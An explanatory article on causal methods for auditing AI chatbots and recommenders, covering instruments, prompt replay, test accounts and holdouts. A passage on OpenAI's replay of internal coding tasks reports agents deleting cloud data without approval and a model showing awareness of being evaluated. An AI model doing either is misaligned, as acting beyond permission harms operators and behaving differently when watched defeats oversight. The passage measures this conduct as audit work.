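Across both prompts, 57.5% of users wrote again after a friendly reply and 31.7% after an unfriendly one. This raw gap of almost 26 points is a badly wrong estimate of the effect of friendliness, because the model is friendlier to people who tend to keep chatting anyway.

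With several instruments or control variables, analysts use two-stage least squares. They predict the treatment from the instruments, then regress the outcome on the predicted treatment. With one yes-or-no instrument and no controls, the estimate equals the Wald ratio.

### Whom the estimate describes

The local average treatment effect (LATE) covers only conversations in which the prompt determines whether the reply is friendly. It is useful to an operator deciding whether to keep the new prompt, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if every reply were friendly, because half the conversations get an unfriendly reply under either prompt.

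Monotonicity fails if telling a model to be friendly makes some replies less friendly. For example, the model might start joking with grieving users, who had received kind replies before. Suppose 25% of replies become friendly and 5% stop being friendly, so the share of friendly replies rises by 20 percentage points. If friendliness raises the chance of another message by 10 points in the first group and 40 points in the second, the instruction raises that chance by 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5 points overall. The Wald ratio is then 0.5 / 0.20 = 2.5 points, well below the effect in either group.

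An auditor of a language model can check for this by running logged requests several times under both prompts. Medical researchers can't do the same, because they can't observe whether a patient who was offered a drug would have taken it without the offer. Since the model's replies are random, it is enough that the new prompt doesn't lower the probability of a friendly reply to any request. The estimate then gives the most weight to the requests for which that probability rises most.

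### Weak instruments

An instrument that barely changes the treatment is called weak. Its estimates are unreliable because dividing by a small change in the treatment magnifies any error in the numerator. Suppose the new prompt also makes all replies longer, and this alone adds 1 point to the share of users who write again. The numerator rises from 2 to 3 points, and the estimate rises from 10 to 15 points. If the prompt had raised the share of friendly replies by only 2 points instead of 20, the same 1-point error would have added 50 points to the estimate.

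Sampling error grows in the same way. With 10,000 independent conversations per prompt, the standard error of the Wald ratio is about 3.5 points if the prompt shifts friendliness by 20 points, and about 35 points if the shift is only 2 points. Auditors usually report an F statistic for the effect of the instrument on the treatment, which should be at least 10 by an old rule of thumb. Here it would be about 870 in the strong case and 9 in the weak one.

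### Amazon's recommendations

An early study of a deployed recommender used sudden bursts of traffic as instruments. In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) asked how many clicks on Amazon's recommendations led to pages that users would have visited anyway. Someone who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat might otherwise have searched for a hat. Counting clicks therefore overstates the recommender's effect.

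The data came from people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their browsing. They made 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million Amazon products between September 2013 and May 2014. Codes in the web addresses showed whether each visitor had arrived through a recommendation or directly, for example by searching. Sharma and colleagues found 4,774 shocks, which were days when a product's traffic was at least five times each of its usual level, the previous day's level and the previous week's average.

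A shock can violate exclusion if whatever caused it also increased interest in the recommended products. When the author George Saunders appeared on a television show to promote a new book, viewers may also have looked for his older books, which Amazon recommended beside the new one. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept only the 4,314 shocks during which direct visits to every recommended product varied by no more than 30% of the jump in visits to the shocked product.

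The estimate is the Wald ratio of extra recommendation clicks to extra visits. Suppose a product normally gets 100 visits and 12 recommendation clicks, and a shock raises these to 1,100 and 42. The extra 1,000 visits produced 30 clicks, a rate of 3%. At that rate, the recommender would have caused 3 of the original 12 clicks. In the study, the rate was also about 3%, and the recommendations caused about a quarter of the clicks. Recommendations brought in about 30% of traffic, so the recommender would have caused roughly 8% of it.

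Allowing direct visits to vary by as much as the shock itself raised the estimate only from 3 clicks per 100 visits to about 4, so the 30% tolerance is a smaller concern, though it seems loose for an effect of this size. A bigger concern is that the final step applies the shock visitors' click rate to ordinary visitors. If people who arrive after a television appearance tend to want one book and leave, the method understates how much the recommender influences everyone else. Stricter tolerances also favour products whose recommendations attract little interest. Sharma and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound, but these problems could make it too low.

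In *Split-door criterion*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2016) later analysed the same data without requiring shocks. They searched for periods when visits to a product were statistically unrelated to direct visits to its recommended products. This produced a more representative set of products, and they estimated that 50% to 80% of recommendation traffic, depending on the category, would have happened without the recommendations. The method assumes that anything that affects both visits to a product and clicks on its recommendations also affects direct visits to the recommended products. This is plausible when searching for a product takes about as little effort as clicking on its recommendation.

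### Reusing a company's experiments

Companies can also use old A/B tests to study features that the tests weren't designed to vary. In *Experiments as Instruments*, Goldman and Rao (2015) used a search engine's internal experiments to estimate how an ad's position affects clicks. Ads that people are likely to click tend to win the top positions, so raw click rates exaggerate the value of position. The effect differed by up to 100% between types of ad. When people searched for a brand, competitors gained much more from a higher position than the brand did.

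*Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (Hartford, Lewis and colleagues, 2016) replaced the two regressions of two-stage least squares with neural networks, so that effects could vary with complicated inputs such as text. A later application to over 20 million records from Bing used the experiment each search had been part of as the instrument. An ordinary regression suggested that moving an ad from first to second place cut its click rate by 70%, while the instrumental variables estimate was 12%.

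Many experiments move ads by changing the model that predicts their relevance. *Causal Estimation of Position Bias in Recommender Systems Using Marketplace Instruments* (2022) points out that analysts can't use predicted relevance as a control in these experiments, because its meaning differs between the arms. The study used an experiment that moved ads but kept the relevance estimates consistent across arms.

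A single test often changes several features at once. For example, a test that shows people more funny videos may also show them fewer serious ones. *Learning causal effects from many randomized experiments using regularized instrumental variables* (Peysakhovich and Eckles, 2017) combines many tests to separate the effects of these changes. This requires at least as many tests as features, and the tests must change the features in different combinations. If all test groups are the same size, the analyst needs only each group's averages and regresses the average outcome on the average features.

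But most A/B tests have tiny effects, and adding more of them doesn't remove the resulting bias. In a simple version of the model with one feature, the estimate approaches:

β + γ × (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + v)

Here β is the true effect, γ is the confounder's effect on the outcome, σ² is the confounder's variance among users, n is the number of users per group, and v is the variance of the tests' true effects on the feature. If v is zero, the groups differ only by chance, and the estimate is the confounded β + γ. If v equals σ²/n, half the bias remains no matter how many tests the company has run.

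Peysakhovich and Eckles therefore keep only tests with large effects on the features. To choose the cutoff, they split each test group in two and check how well the features in one half predict outcomes in the other. The halves share the same test but contain different people, so chance differences between people don't help the prediction. They tried this on 798 test groups from Facebook. Standard two-stage least squares had over 70% less error than a purely observational estimate, and dropping weak tests brought the error close to the best achievable. However, they simulated the outcomes, so exclusion held by construction. In a real product, a test could also affect users through unrecorded features.

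### Decision rules as instruments

An algorithm's decisions can serve as an instrument even if nobody randomised anything. *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) uses the same reasoning as the stateless-model argument. Among cases with the same recorded inputs, an algorithm's decision is unrelated to anything else about the person. But a deterministic algorithm makes the same decision in all of those cases, so the useful comparisons are between cases near a boundary where its decision changes.

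To find cases near a decision boundary, Narita and Yata calculate an approximate propensity score, the average probability of a positive decision among inputs very close to a given case. The analyst makes many small random changes to the case's inputs, runs the algorithm on each version, and records the share of positive decisions. A score of 0 or 1 means that the case is far from any boundary. The analyst keeps the cases with scores between 0 and 1 and uses the algorithm's decision as the instrument in two-stage least squares, controlling for the score. This extends regression discontinuity to rules with many inputs, and it worked in simulations with 100 inputs. To use the method, the analyst must be able to run the algorithm on changed inputs.

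Narita and Yata applied the method to $10 billion of US relief funding for hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. To be eligible, a hospital had to treat a large enough share of low-income patients, provide at least $25,000 of unpaid care per bed, and have a profit margin of 3% or less. Eligibility raised funding by about $14–15 million on average. A simple regression linked each extra $1 million to 5.58 more COVID-19 patients in hospital beds, and using eligibility as an instrument without the score gave an estimate of 3.25 more. With the score, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients and were not statistically significant. Eligible hospitals differed from others in size and finances, which probably explains the two positive estimates. An auditor could use the same method to study how a moderation system or router with many inputs affects users.

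### Race in release recommendations

Instruments can also help audit how a system treats people with a given attribute. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) trained a machine-learning algorithm to recommend which defendants in New York City should be released before trial. The algorithm did not receive defendants' race. They tested whether it still recommended release more often for White defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, meaning whether they would miss a court date or be rearrested if released.

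Let T be 1 if the algorithm recommends release, and let Y* be 1 if the person would commit misconduct after release. The estimand is:

Δ = Σᵧ Pr(Y* = y) × { E[T | White, Y* = y] − E[T | Black, Y* = y] }

Y* is visible only for the roughly 73% of defendants whom a judge released, so Arnold and colleagues had to estimate two quantities for each race: μ, the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct, and ρ, the share who would commit misconduct and whom the algorithm would release. The algorithm's release rate is ρ/μ among people who would commit misconduct, and (its overall release rate − ρ)/(1 − μ) among the rest.

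Differences between judges made it possible to estimate μ and ρ. New York assigns judges to shifts by rotation, so judges working at the same court and time see similar defendants, but some release more of them. If one judge had released everyone, μ and ρ could be calculated directly from that judge's cases. No judge did, so Arnold and colleagues estimated μ by plotting misconduct among released defendants against each judge's release rate and extending the trend to 100%. They estimated ρ the same way. The data covered 595,186 cases and 268 judges.

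| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released (μ) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Would commit misconduct and recommended for release (ρ) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
| Release rate among those who would not | about 85% | about 83% |

The last row is a rough calculation from the algorithm's overall release rate of 73% and its raw racial gap of 10.4 points. About 39% of all defendants would commit misconduct, so weighting the two gaps by each group's share of defendants gives 0.39 × 16.5 + 0.61 × 2.5, or about 8 points. Arnold and colleagues estimate 7.9 points, roughly three-quarters of the raw gap. A simpler algorithm had a disparity of 6.7 points, out of a raw gap of 9.1.

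The method doesn't need monotonicity, so one judge may be strict about theft and another about drugs. It depends on extending the trend correctly, but three ways of doing so gave similar results, from 7.9 to 8.6 points. The exclusion restriction may fail, because judges also set bail and other conditions that could affect how people behave after release. An estimate from released defendants alone would have been 1.2 points lower, so the correction was fairly small in this case.

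The disparity looks more or less serious depending on how fairness is defined. Most of it arises because the algorithm is more lenient towards White defendants who would commit misconduct. Among defendants who would not, the gap was statistically significant only when the algorithm released fewer people. Rearrest also depends on the police. If they rearrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, Black and White defendants with the same Y* have not behaved the same way, and the estimate may understate the disparity.

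Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) apply the same idea to judges and attribute two-thirds of the racial gap in their release rates to unequal treatment of defendants with the same misconduct potential. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) use judge assignment to build algorithms that remove the disparity and predict more accurately.

An AI platform could run a similar audit if it assigned flagged accounts to human reviewers at random. A reviewer must leave an account active for the platform to learn whether it would break the rules again. Differences in reviewers' leniency could therefore help show whether the flagging system treats equally risky speakers of two dialects alike.

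### Candidate instruments for chatbots

Server assignment may be the most promising instrument for a chatbot. Load balancers spread requests across machines for reasons that usually have little to do with their content. If some machines receive a model update before others, the machine can be an instrument for the model version, provided the log records which machine handled each request. A newly updated machine may also be faster or slower, and response time can affect whether people write again. The auditor can check for differences in speed and compare users' behaviour across machines that run the same version, where behaviour should not differ.

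Routing between a large and a small model is harder to use as an instrument, because routers usually consider the request. An auditor who can run the router could apply Narita and Yata's method. An auditor could also use moments when the large model is at capacity and similar requests go to the small one, but the users differ in busy periods and replies are slower. A valid instrument for the effect of which model answers may not be valid for the effect of one feature of the answers, such as accuracy, because the two models may also differ in tone and length.

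Outages could serve as instruments for how much people use a chatbot, in order to estimate the effect of use on an outcome such as the amount of code they write. Heavy demand can cause outages, so they may coincide with deadlines or busy working hours. A cloud provider failure may also take down other tools people need for their work, which violates the exclusion restriction. If users switch to a rival chatbot, the estimate describes the effect of losing one product rather than all AI help.

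Server region is a poor candidate for an instrument. Regions may receive models at different times, but they also differ in language, law, working hours and connection speed. An auditor might do better with a brief fault that diverts one region's traffic to another, although the longer distance would slow replies.

Default settings can strongly affect use because many people never change them. If an operator switches memory on by default for accounts created after a certain date, whether an account was created after that date could be an instrument for memory use. But the same release may include other new features, and people who join later may differ from earlier users. Randomly assigned access is a better instrument. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) uses random access to an AI assistant as an instrument for its use by customer-service agents at Alibaba. Agents with high customer ratings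 may use the assistant less, so comparing users with non-users would be misleading. The study notes that access might affect agents even when they don't use the suggestions, for example if they learn from reading them.

Some researchers use people's earlier habits as an instrument. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) predicts ChatGPT use from the share of a household's 2021 browsing spent on sites that a chatbot could easily replace. It estimates that using ChatGPT raised time on leisure sites by 1.51 log points between 2022 and 2024, a factor of about 4.5, and barely changed time on productive sites. An effect that large is hard to believe for a typical household. The households whose ChatGPT use depended on their earlier browsing may be unusual, or people who relied on such sites in 2021 may have changed their browsing for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

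Most of these candidates don't change what the model knows about a user, so they mainly help estimate the system's effect on users. Memory is the exception, since it can supply details such as the user's name. A temporary failure of a chatbot's memory service would come closer to testing the user's effect on the system. It would remove stored names from some requests, so an auditor could check whether refusals change more for users with certain names. But it would also remove everything else in memory, so the auditor couldn't attribute the change to the name alone.

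## Controlled audits with replayed prompts and test accounts

An auditor who can run a chatbot's model can test how it responds to a user's name by replaying a logged request with only the name changed and comparing the replies. This is cleaner than relying on a memory failure.

Replay requires logged inputs and a model that still runs. Researchers outside a social network usually have neither, so they run test-account audits. They create artificial accounts, set each account's profile and behavior, and record what the platform shows it. Both methods can measure how a system responds to a user, but measuring how people react to the output requires an added experiment because no real person reads it in either method.

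### The ChatGPT name study

In 2024, Eloundou and colleagues used replay to test whether ChatGPT responds differently to users with different first names. They collected 1.1 million opening messages in English that ChatGPT Plus subscribers had sent in late 2023 and early January 2024. Most fell into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story or creating a résumé. Six OpenAI models answered messages as if the user had a particular name. The researchers used 350 names associated with women or men, most of them also associated with one of four racial or ethnic groups.

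GPT-4o compared pairs of replies to the same message, one for a female name and one for a male name, and judged whether the difference matched a harmful stereotype. Replies vary from run to run, so some pairs match a stereotype by chance. The study therefore subtracted the pairs that matched it in reverse:

Net rate = Pr(pair matches the stereotype) − Pr(pair matches it in reverse)

Suppose a model suggests either education projects or engineering projects, and suggests education to 60% of women and 50% of men. If we randomly pair one woman with one man, 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs match the stereotype and 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% reverse it. The net rate is 10%, the same as the gap between the two groups. If both groups got education projects half the time, 25% of pairs would match the stereotype and 25% would reverse it, so the net rate would be zero.

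In a random sample of messages, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. Stereotypes were most common in open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, averaged above 2% on requests for stories, while the other five stayed below 1% on every task. The study found no statistically significant differences in the quality of replies by gender or race. Versions of the models from before the reinforcement learning stage of training had roughly 3 to 12 times as much bias as the final versions.

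An ordinary log analysis could hardly detect effects this small. If about half of users get a certain kind of reply, detecting a gap of 0.1 percentage points with 80% power takes nearly 4 million independent conversations per group, even without confounding. Replay needs a smaller sample because it compares replies to the same message.

The results depend on the judge, GPT-4o. The researchers initially told it which group had received which reply, and it rated nearly any difference as harmful, often even after they swapped the groups. Hiding the groups reduced the problem. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated strongly with human ratings (0.86). For comparisons of White names with Asian, Black and Hispanic names, the correlations were 0.75, 0.67 and 0.34. The study's finding that racial stereotypes were generally rarer than gender stereotypes is therefore less certain, especially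 for Hispanic names.

GPT-4o-mini's stereotype rates were about twice as high when the user's name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from custom instructions, a profile that users write, so an auditor should insert the name the same way the deployed system does. ChatGPT had access to a name in only about 15% of chats at the time, so the average effect across all its traffic was probably smaller than the replay estimate.

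### What replay holds fixed

Replay uses the same text for every name, so it estimates the direct effect of the name and misses the effects of group differences in writing style and topic, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge.

Replay results can also depend on small details of the request. One message from the LMSYS log asked for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of education and engineering projects in the responses differed depending on whether the user had a female or a male name. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the difference disappeared. An audit with only a few prompts can therefore find or miss an effect by chance. The main advantage of replaying a log is that its requests are varied.

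Audits that use researcher-written prompts cover a narrower range of requests. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested an early 2024 version of GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B with 30 requests for career advice, each sent under eight stated identities. Neither model refused any request, but GPT-4 hedged more when the user was described as a younger man. An auditor who measured only refusals would have missed this difference. Zero refusals in 240 replies from each model is also compatible with a true refusal rate of about 1%, and the prompts avoided sensitive subjects, where refusals are more common.

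OpenAI has since turned the name study into a standard test with more than 600 prompts. Its GPT-5.5 system card reports scores of 0.0128 for GPT-5.1 Thinking, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5, where lower is better. The last three are statistically indistinguishable. OpenAI picked prompts on which GPT-4o-mini showed a lot of bias, then divided the scores by ten because it considers the prompts about ten times as difficult as normal traffic. The results therefore can't show whether bias has risen or fallen since the 2024 study. They may also miss new stereotypes in later models, because the prompts were selected using an older one.

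The test puts the name in a short scripted greeting before the request. The greeting adds a turn, but researchers still can't replay a whole conversation under another name.

### Replaying traffic through a new model

Operators can also replay the same conversation with different model versions. The treatment is then the model version and the outcome is what the model writes, so this design doesn't measure the user's effect on the system or the system's effect on the user. But it holds what people ask fixed, unlike a before-and-after study of an update.

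OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation. OpenAI says researchers remove the old model's reply from a recent conversation, have the new model write another, and count how often the new replies show unwanted behaviour. After release, they measure the same behaviour in real traffic to check the forecast. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a pilot in which OpenAI used traffic from GPT-5.2 Thinking to forecast that 99.9534% of the new model's replies would comply with the harassment policy, meaning about 1 in 2,100 would violate it. The forecast leaves out OpenAI's other safeguards, so the company expected fewer violations in practice.

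*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The method generally forecast misbehaviour better than traditional evaluations. For types of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. Predicting the direction of a change is much easier than predicting its size.

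In a replayed conversation, the earlier turns still come from the old model. If the new model would have refused a request in the first turn, the user might never have sent the fifth message that the auditor is replaying. Traffic also changes between the replay and the release. The ChatGPT study excluded conversations with attached files.

Replay is harder for agents, because their actions change files and other software. OpenAI uses another language model to simulate the results of those actions. In a replay of internal coding work, seriously objectionable actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, were more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real internal use. This supports the method, although the same kind of automated monitor labelled both sets of data and could have made the same mistakes in each.

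OpenAI (2026) replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Among tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Awareness that a model didn't write down could still have affected the result.

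OpenAI also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the real record in pairs of real and replayed ones. It picked the replay 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### The topic of an earlier conversation

An auditor can also keep the request the same and change the conversation before it. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, used about 34,500 English chatbot conversations whose users had reported details such as their age, gender and ethnicity. They added the same questions to each conversation, 50 each on salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics, and had three open models answer them. Because the questions were the same for everyone, any difference in the answers came from the earlier conversation.

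Differences between groups were small. When groups differed significantly in the salaries the models recommended, the gap between the two furthest apart averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. On the other subjects, it never exceeded 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 of the 50 questions. Individual conversations moved the recommended salary by much more, up to $20,000. The models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling can't explain this spread. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because it compares group averages with the most extreme individual cases.

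The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the answers better than demographics, emotion or readability. For example, whether someone had discussed a job search or travel mattered more for salary advice than the person's age or gender. The models also seem to have trouble inferring who the user is. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked a larger model, Kimi K2.6, to guess seven of the user's traits from a conversation. It did better than always guessing the most common answer on only two, gender and English proficiency.

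A model's recommendations can differ widely between individuals but only slightly between groups. Suppose a model recommends $80,000 after a conversation about job searches and $78,000 after one about travel. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B discussed job searches, the averages are $79,200 and $78,800. Individuals who discussed different topics get recommendations $2,000 apart, but the group averages differ by only $400.

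Adjusting for the earlier topic would remove that $400 gap even though one group does get lower salary advice, so an auditor should report the gap with and without the adjustment. To make this adjustment, the auditor needs a log that includes the earlier conversation, because the topic of the salary question itself is the same for everyone.

Differences in topic might produce larger group gaps than these in real use, where people choose their own topics. Researchers supplied the opening message in about three-quarters of the conversations in the larger of the two datasets. In the smaller one, they asked for a conversation about values or a controversial subject about 61% of the time.

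### Test accounts on YouTube and X

A recommender responds to a long history of behaviour, so to find out what it would show someone, an auditor needs an account with a similar history. In 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues built YouTube bots that first watched the same videos as real people. One bot then kept following the person's actual history, while others followed recommendations according to a fixed rule, such as always choosing the next suggested video. The difference between what the two kinds of bots watched estimates the recommender's effect on viewing, compared with people's own choices.

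On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users had, especially when those users watched a lot of it. When bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside the video lost their partisan slant within about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more slowly. These results show what would happen if people just followed the recommendations. Real people choose among them, and someone who always chooses the most partisan one could have a very different experience.

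Copying real users doesn't show whether a platform responds to who someone is or to what they do, because the two usually go together. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separated them with 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the 2024 US election. A language model controlled each account according to one of 14 personas, which described a person's demographics and politics. It decided whether to like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Each persona had 80 accounts, which the researchers randomly assigned to a baseline profile or to one with a different age, gender or location. For a persona π, the effect of changing a profile signal from s₀ to s₁ is:

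Effect = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

Y might be the share of political posts in the account's feed. In this design, the agent makes decisions the same way for every account, but its actions can differ because they depend on what it sees. If X shows more political posts to accounts that list an older age, the agent may like more of them, and X may then show it even more. The estimate includes this feedback, so it measures the effect of the profile over the whole period, not how X would treat two accounts with different profiles but identical histories.

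Changing a persona's age, gender or location made little difference on average, but the effects varied between personas, and about twice as many were statistically significant as would be expected by chance. Roughly half of the significant effects are therefore probably false positives, and the audit can't show which ones. The audit is better evidence that X responds to profile signals in some way than that it treats any particular kind of user differently.

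Agents with the same instructions may also diverge. *The Illusion of Intervention* warns that a language model fills in traits its persona leaves open, and may fill them in differently depending on what it encounters. A simulated 30-year-old man might talk like a serious athlete to a technical health coach and like a less active man to a more general one. To check for this, the paper suggests asking the simulated user about something the treatment can't change, such as race, and comparing the answers. Morosini and colleagues assume that an agent's reaction depends only on its persona and the current post, which should allow less of this drift than a long conversation would.

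### TikTok's advertising and the problem of repeating an audit

Auditors can answer regulatory questions with even simple test accounts. The European Union's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, but its definition of advertisements covers only promotions that the platform is paid to show. In *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) created three pairs of TikTok accounts, each with one minor and one adult who had the same interests. Over ten days, TikTok showed these accounts 7,095 videos, 1,346 of which contained some form of advertising. The audit measured whether the advertising matched each account's interests, which is an effect of the user on the system.

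The formal advertisements that minors saw showed no sign of profiling. Other commercial videos, such as influencers' paid promotions, matched minors' interests closely, whether or not the creator had labelled them as advertising. This match was five to eight times as strong as it was for formal advertisements shown to adults. It could arise without TikTok targeting advertising at children, because a recommender that shows football videos to a football fan will also show videos in which footballers promote boots. But the effect on the child may be much the same, and the law doesn't cover it.

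The thousands of videos came from only six accounts, so a single unusual account could noticeably affect the results.

TikTok audits have also been hard to reproduce. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) tried to repeat studies of how location, viewing time, likes and follows affect recommendations. The researchers had to rewrite much of the audit because the website had changed and the original methods had flaws, which took about nine person-months. They ran pairs of accounts that differed in one factor, with four sessions of 250 videos each.

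An earlier study found that following a creator had the strongest effect, while the new audit, conducted more than three years later, found that viewing time had the strongest effect. The algorithm may have changed less than this suggests. Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of their own accounts, and found that the recommender may not have used likes and follows in some tests. Following also seemed not to work on TikTok's website, even for ordinary accounts. In those tests, the bot clicked the button, but the treatment may never have taken place.

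This problem could be seen in the platform's own log but not from the test accounts alone. The findings changed when the researchers used another measure of personalisation or slightly different topics of interest. Randomness was not the main difficulty, since some tests gave the same results when repeated a short time later. A single audit may therefore be accurate for one set-up in one month and still be a poor guide to the platform in general.

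### Twitter's long-running holdout

A platform can avoid artificial behaviour altogether by experimenting on its real users. When Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, it randomly kept about 1% of users on a chronological one. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used this holdout group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, to study how ranking affected the political posts people saw in 2020. This is an effect of the system on its users, although the outcome is what they saw and not how they reacted. The study measured amplification as:

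Amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached / share of holdout users reached) − 1

In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the mainstream political right more than the mainstream left. In Canada, for example, ranking amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%. In Britain, it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. All four parties reached more people through the ranked feed.

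Random assignment makes the two groups comparable, but it doesn't show why the algorithm favoured the right. One possible reason is that the right posted more engaging material. The groups could also influence each other, because if someone with a ranked feed reposts a politician, followers in the holdout group may see the post too. The comparison therefore doesn't show exactly what Twitter would have looked like if nobody had a ranked feed.

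Morosini and colleagues consider platform experiments the strongest evidence of this kind, but note that they are rare and depend on the company's willingness to run them. Outsiders also can't choose the treatment. Twitter's holdout could measure the effect of ranking, but not how ranking responds to a user's stated age.

### Choosing between the methods

| Method | Realism | Control | Coverage | Durability |
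|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Real requests, but no user reactions | Exact control of one input | Many requests, usually one reply each | Repeatable while the data and model remain available |
| Scripted accounts | Real platform, artificial behaviour | Control of profile and actions | Usually few accounts | Can fail when the site or algorithm changes |
| AI-agent accounts | Real platform, more varied behaviour | Control of profile and persona | Only the personas the auditor creates | Also depends on the agent's model |
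| Platform holdout | Real users and system | Random assignment, chosen by the company | Potentially the whole user base | Can run for years if the company allows it |

The agent study on X and the Twitter holdout both found that the ranked feed amplified the right. The agents saw more right-leaning content in X's ranked feed than in its chronological feed, with no significant increase in left-leaning content. The two studies took place four years apart, under different owners, and had very different strengths, so their agreement makes a general tendency to amplify the right more credible, but it doesn't show that the effect stayed the same size. The agent study compared the two feeds on the same account, but X's ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the result reflects both ranking and a wider choice of posts.

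Audits of YouTube can reach different results without contradicting each other because they use different baselines. Mosnar and colleagues cite audits in which following recommendations led away from reliable sources and towards extreme content, whereas Hosseinmardi found, using bots, that recommendations made viewing less partisan. Recommendations may lead a bot that starts with a neutral video towards the extremes, yet still offer a committed partisan milder videos than that person would choose. YouTube also changed its algorithm in 2019, so audits from before and after then may describe different systems.

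Studies of chatbots differ on how much a user's background matters. In the film experiment by Yan, Wu and Le, planted cues to race and age changed all five models' recommendations, but Neplenbroek and colleagues found only small differences between demographic groups in real conversations. The tasks differed, but realism probably also explains part of the gap. An invented conversation can include slang, food and hobbies that all point to one group, while most real conversations reveal much less. Real conversations are therefore a better guide to how much difference such cues usually make, though the film experiment is better evidence that models can respond to them.

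## How closely adjusted estimates match experiments

Researchers measure how much error remains after adjustment by estimating an effect from observational data alone and comparing it with an experiment's result. The two estimates must cover the same population, treatment and outcome, or they may differ for reasons unrelated to confounding. Both also contain chance error, so a close match can be luck.

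Robert LaLonde made the best-known early comparison in 1986, using a randomised US job-training programme and comparison groups from national surveys. Many standard adjustment methods failed to reproduce the experiment's estimate of how much the programme raised earnings.

Technology companies have since made much larger comparisons possible. Those described here measure how a system affects people or their devices. Replay could provide the benchmark for estimates of how a user attribute affects a language model. An auditor could adjust the gap between two groups in a log, then compare it with the gap that appears when only the attribute changes.

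### A Windows feature that some users chose

*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) studies a Windows feature that the published data do not identify. For two weeks in December 2022, Microsoft switched it on for a random 2.6% of 435,170 devices. In a separate sample of 445,286 devices, 4.5% had users who had turned it on themselves. The devices whose users had turned it on were in use for about 54 hours over the two weeks, compared with 38 hours for the others, so a raw comparison would mix the feature's effect with the effects of heavy use.

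One outcome was a general measure of performance that the feature wasn't designed to change. Young and Dillon first dropped devices from both samples that were very unlikely or very likely to have the feature, given their recorded characteristics, which removed 32% of the opt-in sample. They then applied a doubly robust estimator.

| General performance | Raw difference | Raw, after trimming | Trimmed and adjusted |
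|---|---|---|---|
| Users chose the feature | 1.21 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Microsoft assigned it at random | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The adjusted estimates agree almost exactly. Four other methods, including ordinary linear regression, also gave intervals that contained the experimental estimate.

The match is less decisive than it looks because the experimental estimate is adjusted too. Randomisation should make adjustment almost unnecessary in a sample this large, yet adjustment halved the experiment's full-sample difference from 0.43 to 0.21. Devices that received the feature at random were also in use for 0.077 standard deviations longer than the others, about eight times the typical chance difference. Young and Dillon accepted the randomisation because only one characteristic differed by more than 0.1 standard deviations, but that rule of thumb ignores sample size. Perhaps rarely used devices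 were less likely to receive the feature. Whatever caused the imbalance, a confounder missing from the adjustment could have distorted both estimates.

The quality of the prediction models also mattered. Young and Dillon tuned their models by testing settings, such as the depth of decision trees, on data held back from fitting, and averaged 50 runs of each model. When they used poorly tuned flexible models, some estimates were as biased as the raw means. A random forest with default settings gave an effect of −55, with a standard error of 84, on an outcome that averages about 4. Another method worked nearly as well untuned, but an auditor can't assume that will happen. Models that predicted better generally gave estimates closer to the benchmark, and an auditor can check predictions without an experiment.

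The same steps worked less consistently on LaLonde's data. With one survey as the comparison group, four methods gave earnings gains of about $1,100 to $2,400, while the experimental estimate was $1,761. With the other survey, three methods gave gains of about $1,000 and matching gave a loss of about $1,300, while the experimental estimate was a gain of $1,775.

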